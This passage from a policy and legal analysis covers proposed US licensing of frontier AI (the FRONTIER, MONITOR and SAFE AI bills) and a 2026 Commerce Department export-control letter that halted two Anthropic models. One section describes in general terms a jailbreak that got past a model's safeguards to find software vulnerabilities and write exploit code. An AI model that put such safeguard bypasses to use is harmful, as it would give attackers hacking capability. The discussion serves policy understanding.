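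The FCC asked the company to respond, took written arguments and evidence, and voted unanimously in October 2021 to revoke. It found that the Chinese government could use the company to access or disrupt American communications. It also found that the company had lacked candor and willfully broken two of the five commitments, and that further mitigation would not help. The company had 60 days to end the services.

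On appeal, the company argued that it should have had a live hearing before a neutral official. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in December 2022. It held that neither the Constitution nor any statute, rule or past practice entitled the company to more than a hearing on paper, and that the unclassified evidence was enough to support the decision.

The government therefore won, but the revocation came 18 months after the recommendation, and the company kept operating in the meantime. A frontier model could be obsolete before a similar proceeding ended. The revocation also applied only to services that need a section 214 authorization, so China Telecom could keep running data centers in the United States. Similarly, an AI license limited to public release would not cover internal use.

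Section 214 does not mention revocation. When China Unicom's American arm challenged the FCC's power to revoke, a divided federal appeals court in California held in 2024 that the statute implied that power. Since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the statutes it administers, Congress would be wise to state this power explicitly in any AI licensing law.

### From Senate testimony to bill text

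Licensing became a mainstream proposal for AI in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He called for a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could "take that license away". Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues included licensing among their options for enforcing safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework in which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models.

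The idea then lost its best-known corporate supporter when Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how federal concern moved from safety toward the harms of overregulation. Companies increasingly asked for transparency rules instead. For example, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and risk plans before release.

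In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a long discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed private organizations to verify developers' safety work (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*). Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced its frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

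Senators were also working on a power to block models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws. By early December, Congress had three detailed measures before it, none of which is law: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act.

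### The FRONTIER Act: a license for the verifier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, licenses the organizations that check AI developers rather than the developers themselves. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must hire one of these independent verification organizations. A new under secretary of commerce grants their licenses and can revoke them.

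The verifier gets access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and its work covers internal use as well as release. At least every six months, it must report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. The developer does not have to wait for a favorable report before releasing a model.

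The verifier measures the developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an unusual standard for a safety law. A model that might speed up cancer research could pass despite a real chance of mass casualties, if its expected benefits were large enough. Someone also has to estimate the benefits and the risk, and for a new model those estimates will be little better than guesses. A ceiling on the risk itself would be easier to defend to the people who bear it.

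The bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the state laws, so the under secretary could not extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing.

The power to stop a model belongs to the secretary of commerce, who may suspend its development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary can't issue another on the same facts. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding.

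These powers may be wider than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving specified dangers. The harm could therefore be years away, as long as the risk exists now. A court might still give "imminent" its everyday meaning, so Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying whether the harm must also be imminent.

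According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it. Disobeying an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $3.65 billion over a year for a single violation. The July bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

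That version would have stopped states from adding new rules on the same subjects. The revision would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte does not sponsor it.

### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Strictly speaking, that requirement is preclearance, and it becomes a license if the regulator can also attach lasting conditions to the approval and withdraw it later.

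Under MONITOR, independent verification organizations do the evaluations. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put government employees in a similar role. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

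The SAFE draft also covers model development. CAISI could require a company to state and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to keep a set level of human oversight over its research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A regulator would normally attach rules like these to a development license, but SAFE would impose them without requiring developers to apply for permission to train a model. Companies may therefore face closer supervision under SAFE than under MONITOR, even though MONITOR is the licensing bill.

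| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Release of an advanced model | Company size for verification; imminent catastrophic risk for an order | Internal or external deployment |
| **Evaluator** | Independent verification organizations | Private verifiers with a federal license | Government staff inside the company |
| **If the government is silent** | No release | Release may proceed | Release can apparently proceed after testing |
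| **Power to stop** | Refusal of approval | Emergency orders of 45 and then 90 days | Secretary can block release; emergency halts |
| **Instrument** | Preclearance, or a license if approval is conditional and revocable | Notification and private audits, with an emergency power | Compulsory testing and review, with binding standards |

Under MONITOR or SAFE, a developer could challenge a final refusal or block in court under the general rules for agency decisions, unless Congress wrote special ones. Judges would find it easier to review a decision based on SAFE's published standards than one based on an official's overall sense of danger.

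### Does licensing protect the companies it regulates?

When a market leader asks for licensing, as Altman did in 2023, competitors suspect it of self-interest. The fixed costs that Biber and Ruhl warn about weigh most on small firms, and licensing can also give established companies a chance to oppose newcomers. In 1963 a small company, later known as MCI, asked the FCC for permission to run a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis. AT&T and other established carriers fought the application, and the FCC did not approve it until 1969, by four votes to three.

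A license can also increase competition. For decades AT&T stopped customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its telephone network, saying it might cause damage. The FCC struck down that ban in 1968, and in the 1970s it set up a registration program under which any manufacturer whose phone met published technical limits could sell it for connection to the network. Many competitors then entered the market. MCI had to persuade officials that the public needed its service, while a phone maker only had to pass a test. That difference probably explains much of the difference in outcome, and it is a reason to worry about AI licensing while the tests remain immature.

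Defenders of the current bills reply more simply that small companies are exempt. FRONTIER's verification duty starts at $10 billion in development spending, so it won't apply to small start-ups. The cost falls instead on a company about to cross that threshold, which may be the one most likely to challenge the leaders, but a company that has spent $10 billion can afford an auditor.

Another worry is capture, in which the regulator comes to see things as the regulated companies do, or the companies write the rules in the first place. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. If the company best known for asking for regulation proposes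 a weak bill, legislators have reason to be wary of any developer's draft.

Private verifiers create another risk of capture, because the developer chooses and pays them. Issuers likewise chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. FRONTIER requires verifiers to prove their independence from the industry, and a verifier loses its license if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves willful misconduct. Without some protection, few insurers would cover a firm that verifies frontier models. Still, the threat of losing a license may not be enough to discipline a verifier that depends on a few very large customers.

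Government evaluators would avoid the payment problem. Khan notes in a commentary on OpenAI's proposal that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. But qualified evaluators would be difficult to hire. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026) criticizes the July bill for doing little to establish even the office that would supervise the private verifiers, and SAFE's evaluators would need far more technical skill than supervising verifiers requires.

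### Political favoritism and slow standards

An official who can refuse a license can ask for something in return for granting it. In July 2025 the media company Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that President Trump had brought over a CBS interview. At the time, Paramount needed the FCC to approve the transfer of CBS's broadcast licenses to a new owner, Skydance. The FCC approved the transfer about three weeks later, after Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias and to end diversity programs. Paramount said the settlement and the approval were unrelated. Whether or not that is true, a company that needs federal approval has a strong reason to avoid a fight with the president.

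Chatbots answer political questions, so an AI license would give officials similar leverage, even though the Constitution limits what they may do about speech. MONITOR's default makes the problem worse, because an official could punish a developer simply by not acting on its application. FRONTIER gives officials less discretion. They must act in writing and carry the burden of proof, and Congress gets a copy of each order within three days. Yet the July text requires publication only of final orders, so a secretary could halt a model for up to 45 days without telling the public. Congress could also require a short public notice of provisional orders, with the dangerous details omitted.

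All of this assumes that someone knows what to require of a developer. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers rather than simply funding CAISI to run the tests, "because the tests don't exist yet". The Foundation for American Innovation similarly praises FRONTIER for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, warned in a statement carried by Capitol Releases against writing perfect rules and freezing them. Under the bill, each verifier must plan how its methods will keep up with new models, and it can lose its license if those methods become obsolete.

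Before granting a verifier a license, the under secretary has to find that its methods are adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The government therefore still needs nearly as much expertise as it would to write the standard itself. Competition among verifiers may still produce better tests than a single agency would, provided developers don't pick the most lenient verifier.

The delay is easier to estimate. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. FRONTIER is hardly faster, because the under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers have up to a year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets its license. A bill that passed in early 2027 might not produce a mandatory assessment until the second half of 2028.

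The SAFE draft partly addresses this by letting the secretary of commerce issue emergency halts almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". During the first 18 months, though, the secretary would have to recognize such a danger without most of the inspections and standards the law is meant to provide.

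## Export control: a license requirement imposed by letter

In June 2026 the Commerce Department halted two models without the emergency powers that these bills would create. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license to export them. That night Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Congress wrote the export-control laws to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries, and it is unclear whether they apply when a customer in Toronto types a question into a chatbot.

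### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the regulations, but most exports need no license. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

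BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, which gives the reasons for controlling each one. The exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether the export needs a license. An advanced AI chip, for example, needs a license for China but not for Canada. End-use and end-user rules add restrictions that apply even to items that are not on the list. A company can usually ship an office printer abroad without a license, but not to Russia's military intelligence service. License exceptions waive the requirement in certain cases. One lets an engineer take listed equipment on a business trip and bring it home. The regulations generally don't cover information that a company has published without restriction.

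An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Iranian colleague, the regulations treat this as an export to Iran, known as a deemed export. The rule applies only to foreign persons, a category that excludes permanent residents of the United States.

BIS needs months to amend its list, so several end-use rules let it send a company an is-informed letter instead. The letter takes effect immediately, binds only its recipient, and is not public unless someone releases it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow. In August 2022, for example, BIS told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licenses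 to sell their best AI chips to China, and it published a general rule that October.

A company that needs a license applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to resolve it or send it to the president. An exporter that hears nothing still cannot ship, so export licensing has the same default as preclearance.

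### How encryption controls loosened

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so a company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a State Department license. The government restricted these exports because foreign targets who encrypted their messages well would be much harder to spy on. But online shops needed the same software to protect credit card numbers, and foreign companies had begun to sell it. Some programmers also challenged the controls in court, including Daniel Bernstein, who sued on free-speech grounds. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list, and the department then relaxed the rules in stages.

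| | What the exporter had to do | If the government was silent | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Until 1996** | Get a State Department license for strong encryption | No export | License |
| **From 2000, most products** | Submit the product for a one-time technical review | Export could begin after 30 days | Review |
| **From 2000, published source code** | Email the government the code's internet address | Export could proceed at once | Notification |
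| **From 2010, most ordinary products** | Register, classify the product itself and report once a year | Export could proceed | Notification |
| **From 2021, most published source code** | Nothing, if the code used standard cryptography | Export could proceed | None |

BIS still requires makers of more sensitive products, such as code-breaking tools or powerful network equipment, to file a classification request and generally wait 30 days before exporting them. Some sales to foreign governments still need a license. The government thus came to use several instruments for one technology, each matched to the risk.

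AI controls could loosen in the same way, but encryption was an easier case. An engineer can describe an encryption product on a form by its algorithms and key lengths, and a new version needs no new request unless the encryption has changed. Nobody can work out a model's hacking ability from its specifications, and any further training may change that ability. Foreign competition also helped persuade the government to loosen its encryption controls, because restricting American products achieved little once foreigners could buy equivalents elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it said that other models could already do what had alarmed the government.

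### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, through Project Glasswing. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test Fable's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release. Anthropic made the weaker claim that officials had raised no obstacle to it.

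Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

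The letter did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so it cut off everyone. It had good reason to be cautious, because BIS can impose civil penalties for many export violations even if a company did not know it was breaking the rules. FedEx challenged this policy in court after paying $500,000 to settle charges that it had carried aircraft parts and equipment to buyers on a government blacklist. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). For each violation, the statute allows a penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and a service with hundreds of millions of users could commit many violations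 within hours.

Between June 14 and 23, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority. On June 23, an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government.

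**June 26.** Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed offline.

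On June 30, a third letter withdrew the license requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 became available again on July 1. The legal restriction on Mythos 5 had ended too, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners would get the model.

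The second letter narrowed the license requirement and the third removed it. Neither granted a license, so the departments that review license applications had no formal decision to make. As under a license, Anthropic could sell its models on conditions that an official could enforce by withdrawing permission. But a normal license states its conditions, and the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments to Lutnick are not public.

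### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, led to the letter. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The government described the jailbreak as grave. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An unnamed official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), adding that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national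 security systems. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

These reasons are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Better safeguards would address a jailbreak, while a suspicious partner could lose its access. The government's own systems would need time regardless of what Anthropic did. Without a stated reason, the company had to guess which problem to solve.

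Anthropic presented the finding as minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the letter, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

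Fable 5's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would have to look very safe to get through. Anthropic also argued that a jailbreak can therefore get past the filters without reaching anything dangerous. It put Amazon's finding in that category and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

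Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which a skilled attacker might have developed further. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the government has not published any evidence to rebut the results.

According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said at a House hearing in July that the decision had rested on an evaluation of the models' risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic, however, says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, either CAISI changed its assessment or the decision was based on something other than the strength of the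 safeguards.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The episode therefore changed the model's safeguards, but it probably did not make the public much safer.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, only one of which had to cover his action. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act. It directs the department to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress expected the department to use is-informed letters under this section. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before.

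The difficulty lies in the word "identified". Subsection (a) sets up a process for identifying emerging technologies essential to national security, and it requires public notice and comment. When the law was new, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* described this as an interagency process that BIS would lead. Anthropic's models were three days old when the letter arrived, and the department had not sought public comment on them. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the House members raised this issue and asked on what basis the department could bypass the process, if it had done so.

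The government could reply that "interim" controls would be useless if they had to wait for public comment. This is reasonable as policy, but it does not fit the text well, because the interim letter replaces the regulation that would normally follow identification, not the identification itself. The government might do better to argue that it had already identified a broader category of technology that included these models.

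Kessler told the House hearing that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for license applications, and that this one did not need to. He was describing BIS's general practice, and he is probably right about letters issued under its end-use rules. But his answer does not settle whether a letter issued under section 4817 can skip the identification process described in that section.

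Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which does not require prior identification. It lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use by certain countries. To rely on it for the entire June letter, the government would have to show that the models were items subject to the regulations, that giving customers access exported them, and that a rule about certain countries could justify a worldwide restriction.

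### Are a model's weights technology?

The government's case is easiest to make for model weights, which Rozenshtein calls the "cleanest fit" for export control because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. BIS took a similar view in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule and not enforce it, but an is-informed letter can cover items that are not on the list.

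Mayer Brown points out that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick did not name the item for which Anthropic's models were required. He also restricted the "models" themselves instead of their weights or source code. BIS had never restricted models as such.

The government could answer that a model is software if it is not technology, and the regulations cover both. That argument would support controlling copies sent abroad but not deemed exports, which cover technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. If a court saw weights as more like object code, the letter could not lawfully have stopped a foreign engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office from working with them.

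Even a valid control on weights would affect few people, mostly Anthropic's foreign employees, because ordinary customers send requests to a model on someone else's servers and never receive a copy. Rozenshtein warned that the control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. The June 26 letter removed that obstacle for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

### Does using a model export it?

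The shutdown of a public service therefore depended on treating use as export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this is a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a "release", and in a 2016 rule BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees an answer but not the weights, architecture or source code.

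BIS's earlier advice supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export if they do not receive the software or its source code. According to Mayer Brown, cloud companies have widely relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

The government's best reply is that models can be copied through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If a foreign laboratory can extract much of a model's value through its answers, a rule that protects only the weights misses an important route. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the regulations do not treat sharing object code as a deemed export, even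 though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. The analogy is persuasive for an ordinary customer who asks a few dozen questions a day, but less so for an organized campaign of millions of queries. Lutnick's letter, however, did not distinguish between the two.

Congress has been considering a more direct solution. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that current law does not cover such use. Courts are wary of such inferences because members may support a bill simply to remove doubt about what current law covers.

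Anthropic had another argument, that the regulations exempt widely published software and Fable 5 was available to the public. The essay calls this a plausible way out, but the argument is difficult to reconcile with the claim that customers never received the model. If the weights stayed secret on Anthropic's servers, it is hard to say that the company had published them.

### Can an answer be technology?

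Rozenshtein suggests a way around the problem of release. Customers do receive a model's answers, and an answer might be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Suppose Mythos 5 gave a foreign user working instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. Emailing those instructions abroad could be an export, and it is not obvious why sending them through a chatbot should be different.

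This theory supports a much narrower control than the one in the letter. Most of what a general-purpose model writes, such as a translated menu, is not technology in the legal sense. Even in cybersecurity, the control list exempts information that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, which is what many of Anthropic's partners were doing. According to the essay, Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention any category of output. Answers that nobody has requested yet also look more like potential access than like a release.

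In Rozenshtein's view, a complete ban on foreign use would then need a preventive justification, that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers. The legal argument therefore depends on the disagreement about the jailbreak. If the filters worked as well as Anthropic says, banning all answers to prevent the few dangerous ones was disproportionate.

### A rule about certain countries

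Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and the rule also covers a few others, such as Iran and North Korea. Lutnick used Section 744.22 to restrict every foreign person, including a Canadian programmer with no connection to any army.

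The rule refers to a risk of diversion, which gives the government an argument. A restriction limited to Russians would have been easy to evade, because a Russian officer can open an account under a Canadian name and Anthropic admitted that it could not check nationality. But the officer could also use an American name, and the letter left Americans free to use the models. Nationality was therefore at best a rough indicator of the risk of diversion.

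Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. Just Security similarly says that BIS has used such letters before, but less broadly. The earlier letters about chips covered particular products and destinations, so an exporter could comply and keep selling elsewhere.

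Rozenshtein cautiously concluded on June 15 that the government had at least a facially plausible legal framework. Bloomberg had not yet published the letter, so outsiders did not know which provisions Lutnick had used. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after the text was available, called the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Still, both accept that export controls can cover model weights but doubt that they cover everyone who uses a model.

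### Powers that might have fitted better

The government had other options. BIS's January 2021 *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* created the military-intelligence rule and also restricted what Americans may do to support military-intelligence users. This restriction applies even when no item subject to the regulations is involved. It could therefore cover a company that knowingly ran a model for Russian military intelligence, whether or not a chatbot's answer is an export, but it would not have justified cutting off Canadians.

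Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for newly sensitive items. That would give all developers the same technical threshold, although a threshold for remote use would still raise the question of what counts as an "export". The Harvard Law Review essay considers the sanctions laws, which the Treasury Department already uses to restrict some cloud services for Russia. It finds them an even weaker legal basis, partly because they bar the president from restricting "informational materials".

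None of these alternatives would have let Lutnick do so much within a few hours. If a released model gave thousands of strangers a cyber weapon, an 18-month procedure like the revocation of China Telecom's authorization would be useless. But the process was fast because it left out the steps in which a company learns the evidence against it and can correct mistakes.

### Why the courts can do little

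Congress made decisions under the 2018 Act unusually hard to challenge. Section 4821(a) exempts functions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment, license holders' protections and judicial review. A company therefore cannot bring the usual claim that BIS acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence.

A company can still argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but the standard is hard to meet. In the FedEx case, the D.C. Circuit held that the agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough.

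*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) predicts more litigation over the broad terms BIS relies on, because *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference. But the Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act's section on judicial review, and the 2018 Act exempts BIS from that section. The decision may therefore help an exporter less than it helps most regulated companies.

The closest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had put a Chinese spinning mill on its export blacklist over forced labor. The mill argued that the statute allowed listings only for certain security reasons, such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, and that human rights were not among them. The court found the mill unlikely to succeed, because another clause lets the secretary take any other action that is necessary to carry out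 the statute and not prohibited by law. The court also stressed that judges owe the executive branch extra deference on national security.

That reasoning would weaken several objections to the June letter:

- **The identification process.** A court could say that section 4817 tells the secretary to control identified technologies but does not forbid controls on others.
- **The list of countries.** This mismatch is easy to see, but it concerns BIS's own regulation, and the court doubted that breaking a regulation could ever make an action *ultra vires*.
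- **The Remote Access Security Act.** The mill also pointed to a pending bill that would have added the power in question, and the court gave this no weight.

The objection about remote use would probably be the strongest of those left. The catch-all clause allows only actions that carry out the Act, so it would not authorize the secretary to restrict remote use unless that use is an export, a transfer or something else that Congress put under control. A judge would still have to find the error plain, and both Rozenshtein's essay and the distillation argument suggest that reasonable lawyers can disagree. The government might therefore win with a reading of the law that a judge would reject under the ordinary standard. The exemption does not remove constitutional claims.

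### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech builds software for trial lawyers. It is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. On June 23 the company asked the federal district court in Washington to set the directive aside, and it signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

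Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was integral to its platform, and that it could never make up what it lost during the shutdown. It argued that the directive went beyond what the 2018 Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also claimed that the model and its outputs were the kind of informational materials that sanctions laws protect. Anthropic, which had more to lose, complied with the letter and negotiated.

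Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the letter's legality. Legion could have tried to continue, since a defendant usually cannot end a lawsuit by stopping conduct it remains free to resume, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. But once it had access again, the small company had little reason to pay for a test case under a standard that challengers rarely meet.

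## Savings clauses in executive orders on AI

Many people thought that Lutnick's letter of June 12 contradicted Executive Order 14409. Whether it did depends largely on the order's savings clauses, the provisions that state what a legal text doesn't do or affect. Most executive orders end with a few standard savings clauses, which lawyers tend to skip. This order also has an unusual one about licensing.

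Section 3 sets up the classified tests of cyber capability and the voluntary testing framework. In the Federal Register text, section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" shall be construed to "authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new AI models. It lists four activities: development, publication, release and distribution. The standard clauses come in section 5:

- **Section 5(a)(i)** leaves intact any authority that an agency or its head already has by law.
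- **Section 5(b)** requires officials to carry out the order consistently with applicable law.
- **Section 5(c)** prevents the order from creating any right that someone could enforce against the government.

### Does section 3(c) ban licensing?

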